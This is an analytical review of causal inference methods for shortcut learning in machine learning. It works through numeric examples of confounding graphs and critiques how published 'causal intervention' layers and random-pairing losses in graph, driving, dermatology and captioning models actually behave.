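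Real networks do fail, however. Gao and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with five classes. In a chosen share of the training examples, the shape that determines the label appeared with a particular irrelevant shape. The test examples lacked this association. As the share rose from 5% to 100%, the accuracy of networks trained in the ordinary way fell from 34% to 23%, close to guessing.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, also assume that C determines the label and S only correlates with it. In one experiment, a small pattern of nodes determined which of two labels a graph had. The researchers added a purple node to every training graph with one label and a cyan node to every training graph with the other, and made the signal from these colours 100 times stronger than that from ordinary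 colours. On test graphs without the added nodes, four types of network had accuracies between 51% and 60%. When the researchers marked the relevant nodes in every training graph and penalised reliance on the others, accuracy rose to between 71% and 74%, though it varied by about 20 points between runs.

In these training data, colour predicts the label as well as the pattern does, so they give no reason to prefer C over S. P(y|c) is the correct causal quantity, but a network can fit the data perfectly without learning it.

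A second difficulty is that the classifier has to infer C from a photo. Suppose half the animals are sea turtles, 90% of sea turtle photos and 10% of tortoise photos show the sea, and one photo is too blurred to show the shell. If that photo shows the sea, the animal is a sea turtle with probability 0.9. If the photographer had chosen backgrounds at random, the probability would be 0.5.

Liu and colleagues trace this to P(input|c), the distribution of photos of a given kind of animal, which includes its usual backgrounds. Pairing animals and backgrounds at random changes this distribution to

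Σ_s P(input|c,s) P(s) = P(input|do(c))

which is the backdoor formula for the effect of C on the input. So in this graph the dependence between C and S confounds the relation between C and the photo, while the relation between C and the label is unconfounded.

### S affects the label

Annotators who can't make out the animal may guess from the water, in which case the background affects the label. If C and S are dependent because S affects C or because a hidden factor affects both, the path from C through S to Y is then an open backdoor path. S has the same role as gender in the drug example, so P(y|c) and P(y|do(c)) are equal if C and S are independent and otherwise generally differ. If C and Y have no other common cause, adjusting for S removes the whole error. If the 1,000 records came from this graph, setting C to 1 instead of 0 would raise P(Y=1) from 0.36 to 0.64, whereas conditioning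 gives a rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

Requiring independent features makes most sense for this graph. But if C affects S, then S is a mediator, like blood pressure in the drug example, and conditioning is correct. This would be the case if adding a chemical group made a molecule heavier and the extra weight made it more toxic.

### S is a proxy for a hidden common cause

Suppose poverty (U) affects both diet (C) and disease (Y), but the records' only measure of poverty is people's postcodes (S), which partly indicate who is poor. Adjusting for S does not block the path C ← U → Y, but it may reduce the bias.

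The 1,000 records could come from an extreme version of this graph. Let U be a fair coin, let Y always equal U, and let C and S copy U with 80% and 90% accuracy. C has no effect on Y, so P(Y=1|do(C=1)) is 0.50. Conditioning on C=1 gives 0.80, and also adjusting for S gives 0.64, which removes a little over half of the error. Adjustment would remove all of the error if S copied U perfectly and none of it if S were a coin toss independent of U.

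Independence between C and S is not enough in this system. Reweighting the records by inverse propensity to make C and S independent would leave P(Y=1|C=1) at 0.64. This answer would still be wrong because C and U would still be dependent.

### The label affects S

Let C be a gene, Y a disease that the gene makes more likely, and S a drug that doctors prescribe to people with the disease. The graph C → Y → S has no backdoor path from C, so P(y|do(c)) = P(y|c). This holds even though C and S are dependent and S predicts Y among people with the same value of C.

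To generate the 1,000 records from this graph, let C (the gene) be a fair coin, let Y (the disease) have P(Y=1|C=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1|C=0) = 0.2, and let S (the drug) copy Y with 90% accuracy. The correct probability of disease for C = 1 is 0.80, but adjusting for S gives 0.64 and shrinks the gene's apparent effect from 60 percentage points to 28. Among people who take the drug but lack the gene, 69% have the disease, and among people who have the gene but don't take the drug, 69% are free of it, so comparing people with the same prescription hides more than half of the gene's effect. Reweighting the records to make C and S independent introduces the same error.

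Prescriptions would still help someone who only wants to predict who has the disease in the same clinics, since P(Y=1|C=1,S=1) is 0.97. The prediction would fail in a place where doctors prescribe differently.

### The label affects the causal features

In many prediction tasks the label comes first. A disease produces symptoms, and a reviewer's opinion of a film produces the words of the review. If Y causes C, then setting C has no effect on Y, and

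P(y|do(c)) = P(y)

Painting spots on a child doesn't give the child measles, so a classifier that output P(y|do(c)) would give every patient the same probability, the share of people who have the disease. A classifier needs P(y|c) instead. The name "causal features" is misleading in these tasks because C contains effects of the label.

The 1,000 records are also consistent with a graph in which Y causes both C and S. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.50, and C matches Y 80% of the time and S 90% of the time, with independent errors. Then P(Y=1|do(C=1)) is 0.50, because C does not affect Y, and the correct prediction for someone observed with C = 1 is 0.80. The adjusted figure of 0.64 is neither the effect of C nor a calibrated prediction.

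Researchers disagree about which causal direction to assume between inputs and labels. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) assumes that labels cause the input in prediction tasks. Each input has several labels, which may affect one another, so a feature that one label produces can become a shortcut for predicting another. Liu and colleagues find it unnatural to say that pixels cause the label or that the label causes pixels, so they model how an image leads a human annotator to write down a label.

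Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the direction changes which independence a good model should satisfy. They want predictions that would stay the same if S had been different, as when a tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review. They prove that a predictor with this property must satisfy one of the following conditions:

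- If the label causes the features, predictions are independent of S given Y.
- If the features cause the label, and a hidden factor but no selection of records links S and Y, predictions are independent of S.
- If the features cause the label, the link comes from selection alone, and S and the parts of the input it influences add nothing about Y beyond that link, predictions are independent of S given Y.

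Suppose we predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, S is the genre, and fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. A model that infers every reviewer's opinion perfectly will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies. Its predictions are statistically dependent on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same true rating. Training it to make its predictions independent of genre would make it less accurate without making it less reliant on genre.

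Veitch and colleagues use the conditions as training penalties, and warn that the wrong penalty may fail to remove the model's reliance on S or may discard useful information. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy the right one and still change its predictions when someone changes S.

Another approach for this graph is to correct the features instead of the outcome probabilities. *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) does this when each feature is a weighted sum of the label, the confounders and noise. The method estimates the weights by regression on the training data, then subtracts the confounders' contribution from the features in both the training and test data. For example, if a tremor measurement rises by 2 units with a disease and by 3 units with each decade of age, the method subtracts 3 units per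 decade. The corrected measurement depends only on the disease and noise, even if age and disease remain associated in the data.

### Someone selected the records

Datasets rarely include every case. Let R = 1 for the records in the dataset. Models trained on them learn P(y|c, R=1), which may differ from P(y|c) depending on what the selection was based on.

- Suppose the selection depended on C, or on C and S, and Y depends only on C. Then P(y|c) does not change. A collector who keeps sea turtles at sea and tortoises on land makes C and S dependent, but P(y|c) still equals P(y|do(c)).
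- Suppose it depended on S, and S also affects Y. The kept records then have the wrong mix of S for the population. We can still get P(y|do(c)) for the population by averaging P(y|c,s) over the population's P(s), if we know it from elsewhere and S is a valid adjustment set.
- Suppose it depended on Y. If C causes Y and we keep every record with Y = 1 but only a quarter of those with Y = 0, then P(Y=1|C=1) rises from 0.80 to 0.94 and P(Y=1|C=0) from 0.20 to 0.50. The odds ratio between C and Y stays at 16, so we can still measure the strength of the effect on that scale.

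Selecting examples based on both S and Y can create an association between them where there was none. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies have that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict quality in the dataset.

The 1,000 records could have been selected from a larger set in which C affects Y as in the gene example and S is a fair coin flip unrelated to either. Suppose a collector kept every record in which S equals Y and one in nine of the others. S then matches Y in 90% of the kept records, and the counts are exactly those in the table. Because the collector kept the same share of records with Y = 1 as with Y = 0, P(Y=1|C=1) is still 0.80, which is also P(Y=1|do(C=1)). Adjusting for S again gives 0.64.

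If the collector had also preferred one label, conditioning would be wrong too. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020) assumes that selection links the confounders and the label in this way, and that both affect the features in the same way in the training and test data. The regression method described above relies on the second assumption.

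### Which graph do published methods assume?

Liu and colleagues reviewed work that combines causal inference and machine learning, and chose one graph as the most representative. In it, C and S both affect the input, only C affects Y, and an unmeasured factor makes C and S dependent. This is the first graph in the table, so P(y|c) equals P(y|do(c)) even though C and S are dependent. They also mention work in which S affects Y too, because annotators took shortcuts or because C lacks some information about the label. They rule this out by assuming that the labels were prepared carefully, and point out that a model given only inputs and labels could not distinguish the two graphs.

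The survey also finds that many methods based on backdoor adjustment implicitly assume a different graph. In the survey's main graph, the input is an effect of C, so changing the input does not change the label, and P(y|do(input)) is P(y). The adjustment methods instead treat C as information that someone reads from the input, so the input affects C, and C affects Y. S can then be a valid adjustment set for the effect of the input on Y. This graph makes sense if Y is an annotator's judgement of a photo, but not if Y is a disease that shows up in a scan.

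Methods for learning from several data sources, or environments, usually state their assumptions more explicitly. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, list three:

- C alone determines Y, by a mechanism that is the same in every environment.
- Differences between environments affect S more than C.
- The values of C in the test data lie within the range that the training data covered.

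None of these requires C and S to be independent. Qiu and colleagues use the second to find C by looking for the part of the input whose distribution changes least between environments. If a camera logo appeared on the same share of photos in every environment, its distribution would change less than that of the animals, and the method could mistake it for a causal feature.

Following earlier work, they distinguish two kinds of data. C is "fully informative" if Y is independent of S given C, and "partially informative" if it isn't. They mean to cover both, but they also assume that C determines Y completely. Under that assumption, S can't add any information about Y, so only the fully informative kind is possible. The partially informative kind requires a weaker assumption, that P(y|c) is the same in every environment.

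The partially informative kind includes graphs where S affects the label, graphs where S is a proxy for a hidden cause, and graphs where the label affects S. Adjusting for S is right in the first case, only partly right in the second, and harmful in the third, so we can't decide whether to adjust just from knowing that C is partially informative.

### Independent mechanisms are not independent features

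Qiu and colleagues derive their first assumption from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. According to this principle, the processes that generate data are separate modules. Knowing the mechanism that produces an effect from its causes gives no information about how the causes are distributed, and changing one does not change the other. In a structural causal model, this corresponds to assuming that we can replace one function without changing the others.

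The principle concerns distributions such as P(c) and P(y|c), and does not require the variables C and S to be independent. In the turtle photos, the shell and the background are strongly dependent, but the principle holds because the rule that links the shell to the species is the same at sea and in a zoo. If a photographer instead places animals in front of random backgrounds, C and S are independent, but P(y|c) still changes between countries if annotators in one call a terrapin a turtle and those in another call it a tortoise.

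Some methods add a third condition, that the environment is independent of C, so every data source has the same mix of animals. C and S can still be dependent, because the sea turtles in every source may be mostly at sea.

### The objection that confounding features predict the label

Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* that earlier methods, including Causal Attention Learning (examined in the next section), unrealistically assume that S has no predictive power. A molecule's weight, for example, does not cause its toxicity, but the two are strongly correlated.

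This is a fair objection to treating S as pure noise, but it doesn't show that P(y|c) differs from P(y|do(c)). For the two to differ, S would have to predict Y among molecules with the same C, and in Yin and colleagues' own causal graph it doesn't. What they call a backdoor path, S → C → Y, leads from S to Y through C and doesn't connect C to Y through S. Conditioning on C is therefore already correct in their graph, and adjusting for S would change nothing.

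Their method differs from earlier ones in two ways. It trains a second branch of the network to predict the label from S, so that the causal branch does not have to capture everything that predicts Y. It also pairs molecules at random and adds the confounding features of one to the causal features of the other. Yin and colleagues train the representation of this mixture to resemble that of the molecule that supplied C and to differ from those of other molecules, whereas earlier methods compared the network's prediction for the mixture with the original label.

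They tested the method on predicting a solubility score for molecules from the ZINC database. Some tests changed the mix of molecules ("covariate shift"), and others broke spurious correlations that had held in training ("concept shift"). The table compares the method's mean absolute error on the shifted data with those of ordinary training and GSAT, the best earlier method.

| Test | Ordinary training | GSAT | Yin and colleagues |
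|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular scaffold, covariate shift | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| Molecular scaffold, concept shift | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.052 |
| Molecule size, covariate shift | 0.233 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Molecule size, concept shift | 0.141 | 0.104 | 0.058 |

The results were less clear on three sets of chemical reactions, where the method had the lowest error in six of ten comparisons and ordinary training beat it in three. CIGA and DIR, two earlier methods for isolating causal subgraphs, did worse than ordinary training in all 14 comparisons across both benchmarks, though they were designed for classification rather than for predicting numbers.

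The large gains on ZINC are hard to attribute to better handling of confounding. In the first test, the method also more than halved the error of ordinary training on molecules from the same distribution as the training data, from 0.119 to 0.051. Shortcuts help on such molecules, so avoiding them shouldn't reduce the error, and some of the gain must come from something else in the training. Removing the random pairing generally hurt performance more than removing the part that lets S predict the label. None of the experiments changed a molecule's weight while keeping its causal features fixed, so they can't show whether S affects Y.

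### Graphs in which the two kinds of feature are entangled

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, study networks in which neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels, as when scammers mostly phone ordinary customers. They argue that causal neighbours (C) and confounding neighbours (S) are entangled in such networks, and draw a two-headed arrow between them. Both feed into the neighbourhood that the model uses to predict Y.

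In Wang and colleagues' graph, Y is the network's prediction. S affects Y because the network takes S as input, so either C and S need to be independent or the network needs to ignore S. They aim for both. They train one network to pick up the easy patterns, and a second network that gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. They also shuffle the confounding features between examples and penalise any remaining statistical dependence between the two sets of learned features.

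Either step would be enough in principle. If the prediction uses only C, the dependence between C and S no longer matters, as in the first graph. The penalty may still help in practice, because the network has to learn which features belong to C and which to S, and a dependence between the two sets can be a sign that C includes some of S. But if the real C and S are dependent, the network can make the learned versions independent only by discarding information, some of which may be about the label.

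Wang and colleagues report that their method had the best accuracy on six of seven datasets and the second best on the seventh, a network of only 183 nodes. The six include both datasets in which neighbouring nodes are mostly similar, so the method's advantage is not specific to entangled data.

They also ran a controlled experiment to show that recurring patterns mislead ordinary networks. On one synthetic dataset, a standard graph network's accuracy fell from 99% to 55% as the share of edges joining nodes with different labels rose from 10% to 50%. But they raised this share by relabelling nodes, which changes how the graph's structure relates to its labels. The drop may therefore reflect a harder or noisier task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dependence between C and S.

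## What do "causal intervention" layers in neural networks compute?

Some neural networks contain a module that their designers derive from the backdoor or front-door formula and describe as a causal intervention. Those formulas compute P(y|do(x)) from observed probabilities, but a trained network's output depends on its loss function as well as its architecture. In most published examples, the loss compares the output with recorded labels, so a sufficiently flexible network approaches an ordinary conditional probability, whichever formula inspired the module.

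### The graph behind Causal Attention Learning

*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced Causal Attention Learning, a training method for graph neural networks. Its example is predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. A nitrogen dioxide group (C) makes a molecule mutagenic, but most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings (S). A network that relies on the rings will fail on test data where harmless molecules have them.

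The method is still in use. *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applies a version of it to tasks with few labelled molecules, and *Heterogeneous Graph Alignment for Joint Reasoning and Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding it to a model that processes several graphs at once.

In Sui and colleagues' causal graph, the input G determines both C and S, these two determine an internal representation R, and R determines the output. They call the output Y, but it is the network's prediction and not the recorded label, so we write it as Ŷ. The only backdoor path from C to Ŷ is C ← G → S → R → Ŷ. S blocks it and is not a descendant of C, so

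P(ŷ|do(c)) = Σ_s P(ŷ|c,s) P(s)

Their derivation has the same four lines as the one for the drug and gender, and it is correct for this graph.

However, the formula is useful when we can't carry out the intervention, and here we can. The network is a program, so we can hold C fixed, feed in any values of S and average the outputs. This measures how the program responds to its internal features, not whether nitrogen dioxide makes molecules mutagenic. To learn about that, the network has to use the recorded labels, and how it uses them depends on the training losses.

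### Soft masks and three losses

The true division of a graph into C and S is unknown, so the network learns one. An encoder first turns each node into a vector. Two small networks give every node and every edge a pair of scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Multiplying the graph by the first score of each pair gives the "causal" part, and multiplying it by the second gives the "trivial" part. These multipliers are called soft masks because a node can belong 70% to one part and 30% to the other. Each part passes through its own graph layer, which summarises it as a single vector, h_C or h_S.

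Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The supervised loss is the cross-entropy between the recorded label and a prediction made from h_C alone.
- The uniform loss penalises a prediction made from h_S alone for departing from equal probabilities for all classes.
- The intervention loss adds h_C from one graph to h_S from another graph in the same batch, chosen by shuffling, and compares the resulting prediction with the label of the graph that supplied h_C.

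The random pairing in the intervention loss is meant to carry out the backdoor adjustment. Sui and colleagues pair the vectors because swapping parts of the graphs could produce impossible molecules. After training, the model uses only the prediction from h_C.

### What random pairing converges to

In random pairing, each c keeps its own label y, while s is drawn independently from the whole dataset. If q(y|c,s) is the network's prediction, the average intervention loss is

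−Σ_c Σ_y P(c,y) Σ_s P(s) log q(y|c,s)
= Σ_c Σ_s P(c) P(s) [−Σ_y P(y|c) log q(y|c,s)]

The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy between P(y|c) and q(y|c,s). For any c and s, it is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible prediction is

q(y|c,s) = P(y|c) for every s

Averaging this over P(s) still gives P(y|c). The backdoor formula would instead average P(y|c,s), the label frequencies among records that had both c and s. Random pairing discards that information because it combines one record's c and label with another record's s.

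The 1,000 records from the previous section illustrate the difference. Of the 500 records with C = 1, 400 have Y = 1. If we assign each of these 500 a random value of S, about 250 get S = 1, and about 200 of those, or about 80%, have Y = 1. The rate is also about 80% among those that get S = 0.

| Prediction of Y = 1 when C = 1 | S = 1 | S = 0 | Average over P(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on C and S | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
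| Random pairing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

So ordinary training followed by averaging over S gives the backdoor result, whereas random pairing gives the result of conditioning. To get the backdoor result from a network that takes only C as input, we could weight each record's loss by P(s)/P(s|c). Records with C = 1 would then have weight 0.5/0.74 = 0.68 if S = 1 and 0.5/0.26 = 1.92 if S = 0, and the best prediction for C = 1 would be 0.64.

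Whether 0.80 or 0.64 is the better answer depends on the causal graph, as the previous section showed. Shortcut researchers usually have in mind graphs where S doesn't affect the label, so it is fortunate that the loss does not carry out the adjustment they derive.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023) extended the method to pairs of molecules, such as a drug and a solvent, in *Shift-Robust Molecular Relational Learning with Causal Substructure*. Which part of the drug matters depends on the solvent, so they draw s from P(s|solvent) instead of P(s). If each c keeps its own solvent and label, the same derivation gives P(y|c, solvent) as the best prediction, which again doesn't depend on s.

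### Why random pairing can still help

The derivation takes C as given, but the network also learns what C contains, and it can minimize the losses without separating the causal part of the graph from the trivial part. Suppose the causal mask is 1 everywhere and the trivial mask is 0. The supervised loss then reaches its minimum because h_C can use the entire graph. The trivial part is empty, so its prediction can be uniform. The intervention loss also reaches its minimum, because the same uninformative vector is added to every h_C.

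Sui and colleagues dismiss this possibility because, they say, the causal part shares more information with the label than the full graph does. That can't be literally true, since the network computes the causal part from the graph, and no computation can add information about the label. But a real network with limited data may still learn more easily from a smaller input.

The argument for random pairing therefore rests on its effect on training. If the vector h_S mostly describes the background, adding another graph's h_S to h_C makes the background signal in the sum unreliable but leaves the signal from the causal part intact. Training then encourages the classifier to rely on the causal part and the encoder to extract it clearly. Adding noise to training images works in a similar way.

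Sui and colleagues tested this on 8,000 synthetic graphs. Each joined one of four shapes (house, cycle, grid or diamond) to a larger base, either a tree or a random network. The task was to name the shape. In the training data, a chosen share b of the houses had a tree base, as did a share 1 − b of the other shapes. In the test data, base and shape were unrelated. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three standard graph networks (GCN, GIN and GAT), with and without Causal Attention Learning (CAL).

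| Houses on trees in training | GCN | GCN + CAL | GIN | GIN + CAL | GAT | GAT + CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.9 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 92.4 |
| 50% (no shortcut) | 90.9 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 90% | 86.0 | 93.3 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 92.6 |

The GIN results are the best evidence that the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. The method adds five to six points when there is a shortcut and almost nothing when there is none. For GCN and GAT, it adds about four points even without a shortcut, so some of their gain comes from something else, such as the extra layers.

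Without the shuffling, when each h_C was added to its own h_S, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above that of the plain GCN. The plain GCN also tended to mistake other shapes on tree bases for houses, and the method made this error much less common.

On six real datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, the method improved accuracy in every comparison, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points, while the standard deviation across test folds ranged from about one to nine points. Sui and colleagues also tried a range of loss weights and reported results for the best settings, which tends to favour the method with extra weights to tune.

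In the synthetic data, the shape alone determines the label, so P(y|c,s) = P(y|c). Ordinary training on the whole graph and random pairing therefore have the same ideal solution, because P(y|do(c)) equals P(y|c). The experiment shows that random pairing helps a network of limited size find that solution. It doesn't test whether the method removes confounding in data where the two probabilities differ.

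### Confounder dictionaries and the geometric mean

Other designs treat the confounder Z as an unlabeled context, such as the kind of street around a car. They represent the values of Z with a confounder dictionary, a list of vectors usually obtained by clustering the features of the training data or by averaging the features of each category.

With a dictionary, the backdoor formula becomes an average of network outputs:

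P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) softmax(f(x,z))

Here f gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The average requires one evaluation for every z, so designers often replace it with a normalised weighted geometric mean, which needs only one. We raise each probability p(y|x,z) to the power P(z), multiply the results together, and rescale so that they sum to 1 over the labels. If N(x,z) is the softmax denominator, then

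Π_z p(y|x,z)^P(z) = exp(Σ_z P(z) f_y(x,z)) / Π_z N(x,z)^P(z)

The denominator is the same for every label, so rescaling cancels it, and the result is softmax(Σ_z P(z) f(x,z)). Moving the average inside the softmax is exact for a geometric mean, but the backdoor formula requires an ordinary mean.

The approximation can differ a lot from the exact adjustment. In the 1,000 records, the odds of Y = 1 given C = 1 are 36 to 1 when S = 1 and 4 to 9 when S = 0. The geometric mean of these odds is √(36 × 4/9) = 4, which is a probability of 0.80, whereas the ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 0.64. The approximation therefore gives P(Y=1|C=1), as if no adjustment had been made. The exact match with conditioning is a coincidence of these symmetrical figures, but the general problem is that averaging log-odds is a different operation from averaging probabilities. Odds ratios can change without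 confounding for the same reason.

### When the confounder term is a constant

Designers often go further and make f a sum, f(x,z) = f_x(x) + f_z(z). Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning*, do this in an agent that follows written directions through photographs of buildings. The average is then

f_x(x) + Σ_z P(z) f_z(z)

The second term does not involve x, so if P(z) is fixed, it is the same vector for every input. The next layer's bias, a learned constant added to its output, can absorb any value of this confounder term. A network with the module can therefore represent exactly the same functions of x as one without it, and the module can't remove any confounding.

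Wang and colleagues compare two ways of setting the weights. One uses a fixed P(z), the frequency of each z in the training data. The other uses attention, which computes the weights by comparing the current input with each dictionary vector. With attention, the term varies with x, but the weights behave like P(z|x), the weights of ordinary conditioning. Wang and colleagues identify P(z|x) as the source of bias when they introduce the backdoor formula. *Causality is all you need* (2023) likewise combines the geometric mean with an average over inputs, using weights that depend on the current input.

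The agent has one dictionary of 74 keywords from the directions and another of 50 room types. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of weights on buildings that the agent had not seen in training:

| Weights for keywords | Weights for rooms | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor module | No backdoor module | 76.50% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 75.22% |
| Fixed | Attention | 76.59% |
| Attention | Fixed | 77.82% |
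| Attention | Attention | 75.95% |

The version with both weights fixed follows the backdoor formula most closely, but the agent scored 1.3 points lower with it than without the module. Two constants can't change what the network can represent, so the drop must come from other layers in the module or from variation between training runs. The best combination beat the agent without the module by the same 1.3 points.

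The choice of confounders is also doubtful. Words such as "exit" and "kitchen" tell the agent where to go, so they are part of the cause it should respond to. Using them as confounders also violates positivity, because the instruction "turn right into the kitchen" always contains the same keywords. The data has no examples of people receiving that instruction with the keyword "bathroom", so P(y|x,z) is undefined for most pairs of x and z.

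### Averaging before fitting

In a real backdoor adjustment, we first estimate P(y|x,z) from records in which both x and z are known, and then average the estimates with weights P(z). Most intervention layers reverse this order by averaging over the dictionary inside the network and then fitting the averaged output to the recorded labels.

The cross-entropy loss for a given x is −Σ_y P(y|x) log q(y|x), where q is the network's final output. The loss is smallest when q(y|x) = P(y|x), regardless of how the network computes q. Even if a layer implements the backdoor formula exactly, minimizing this loss will still adjust the network's parameters until q(y|x) matches P(y|x).

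Suppose a network receives only C from the 1,000 records and computes 0.5 g(C,1) + 0.5 g(C,0), where g(C,S) is meant to be P(Y=1|C,S). If g is fitted before averaging, g(1,1) is 0.97, g(1,0) is 0.31, and their average is 0.64. If the average itself is fitted, training only requires that average to be 0.80. The two values of g could then be 0.80 and 0.80, or 1.00 and 0.60, and nothing in the data ties either one to the records with the corresponding value of S.

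The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent P(y|x). If it isn't, it will learn the closest approximation it can represent, and a layer that restricts it may improve its predictions on new data. The layer would then be a useful regulariser, like dropout. The formula doesn't guarantee this improvement, so it has to be tested on data where the shortcut no longer holds.

### CausalVAD, a driving model

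In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a confounder dictionary to VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They run a trained copy of VAD over the whole training set and cluster its internal features into 10 prototypes for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for the movement of other road users. They then train a new network, keeping these prototypes fixed.

The new network has two kinds of module. One adjusts the scores for classifying objects and map elements. It compares each object's features with the prototypes, turns the result into an estimated "bias" for each class, multiplies this by a learned strength, and subtracts it from the scores. The other estimates a spurious component of the features and subtracts it through a learned gate.

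Tang and colleagues describe this as a tractable approximation of the backdoor formula, not a proof that the effect can be identified. They assume the scores are the sum a(x) + b(z) of a causal part and a contextual part. With the geometric mean, the score after an intervention is then a(x) + E[b(Z)]. They give the same expression for the ordinary model, so by their own equations the ordinary model already computes the interventional score. The subtraction that follows removes the constant E[b(Z)].

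We can repair the derivation. Under the same assumptions, the two scores are

observed: a(x) + E[b(Z)|x]
after do(x): a(x) + E[b(Z)]

so the correction to subtract is E[b(Z)|x], up to a constant. The modules compute their bias term from x, so it could in principle estimate this quantity. But this would require b to be the real effect of context on the label, and nothing in the training measures that. The loss is the same as VAD's, and it depends only on the scores after the subtraction. If the module subtracts too much, the rest of the network can add it back.

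Tang and colleagues freeze the dictionary because the network could otherwise make the subtraction meaningless by pushing the prototypes towards zero. The network can still make it meaningless through the strength, the gate or the conversion of prototypes into scores, since it learns all three.

The planning loss penalises distance from the human driver's path, so the network learns the driver's typical path given the images. The map, one of the supposed confounders, is already an input to the planner. If the map affects both how other cars move and how the driver responds, a planner that receives the map and the other cars conditions on the map, which blocks this backdoor path without any new module.

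The results on the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives are nevertheless much better than those of VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD that served as the baseline:

| Modules | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (VAD-tiny) | 0.74 m | 0.44% |
| Classification scores only | 0.63 m | 0.26% |
| Features only | 0.57 m | 0.19% |
| Both | 0.54 m | 0.11% |

The ablations vary the modules included, the number of prototypes and the clustering algorithm, but not what the prototypes represent. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would show whether the context they encode matters, or whether any attention module with 4.7 million extra parameters would perform as well.

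Other tests change the inputs directly. Tang and colleagues argue that drivers' past speed is a shortcut, since a model can do well on recorded drives by continuing as before. When they set the speed input to zero, the average error rose about ninefold for both models, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 4.80 metres for CausalVAD. At 0.5 and 1.5 times the real speed, CausalVAD's error also grew by at least as large a factor as VAD-tiny's. CausalVAD was clearly more robust only when the speed input was an unrealistic 100 metres per second. It is more accurate than VAD-tiny but relies on speed about as much.

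CausalVAD appears to depend less on the map. With the strongest noise on the map features, VAD-tiny's error tripled to 2.35 metres, while CausalVAD's rose by 59% to 0.86 metres. But a planner should use the road layout, so lower sensitivity to it is not evidence that the modules removed only spurious influence. CausalVAD also did better than VAD-tiny in two simulators without further training, which suggests that the modules help it generalise.

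### A network for diagnosing skin lesions

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, start from a graph in which independent causal factors (C, the lesion) and spurious factors (S, such as artefacts in the photo) generate the image. They say that the selection of clinical records then links S to the diagnosis Y. Two encoders extract versions of C and S from the image, and a penalty pushes the mutual information between them, a measure of dependence, towards zero. The network also learns a dictionary of 50 spurious prototypes, and its prediction is

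(1/50) Σ_m softmax(F(c, s_m))

where F is a small network that combines c with a prototype.

This step is an ordinary average of softmax outputs, although Jia and colleagues call it a normalised weighted geometric mean. That brings it closer to the backdoor formula, though it weights all prototypes equally rather than by how often each occurs. The dictionary is the same for every image, so the prediction depends on the image only through c. The main term of the loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the recorded diagnosis, so the prediction that minimises it is P(y|c), as with random pairing. Here only the average over prototypes has to equal P(y|c), whereas random pairing requires the prediction for each combination of c and s to equal it.

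If C and S were independent, as their graph assumes, the adjustment would also be unnecessary, because conditioning on c would give the same result.

The ablations report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, on three public datasets:

| Model | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network (ResNet-50) | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Full method | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
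| Without averaging over the dictionary | 77.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Without the independence penalty | 75.2% | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Both components help by more than the one to two points of variation between the five training runs. Performance fell by about four points without the averaging, and Jia and colleagues conclude that marginalising over the spurious dictionary is essential to block the remaining shortcuts. But the averaging hardly affected how well the network separated the two kinds of feature. Without it, the mutual information stayed the same, and the measure of how consistently each causal prototype matched a single diagnosis fell by only 0.01.

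The test and training images also come from the same datasets. A shortcut that holds in both sets raises test accuracy, so a method that only removed shortcuts should have lost accuracy here. The gain therefore suggests better use of the lesion itself. Averaging 50 predictions may help the way combining several models does. A test of deconfounding would need photos in which the link between artefacts and diagnoses differs from that in the training images, for example because another clinic took them.

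### Front-door attention in image captioning

Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020), in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, use the front-door formula because they consider the confounder unobservable. Their confounder is the image encoder's pre-training dataset, which they say influences both the image features (X) and the caption (Y). A model may therefore describe a green apple as red because most apples in the training captions are red.

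This failure is real, but the pre-training dataset can't be the confounder behind it, because the dataset is the same for every image and so can't make X and Y vary together. Yang and colleagues also treat the concept in the picture, such as "apple", as the confounder, but that is a property of the image, not a cause of it. People mostly write "green" for photos of green apples, so P(y|x) already gives the right word. The model goes wrong because it has lost the colour and approximates P(y|apple) instead.

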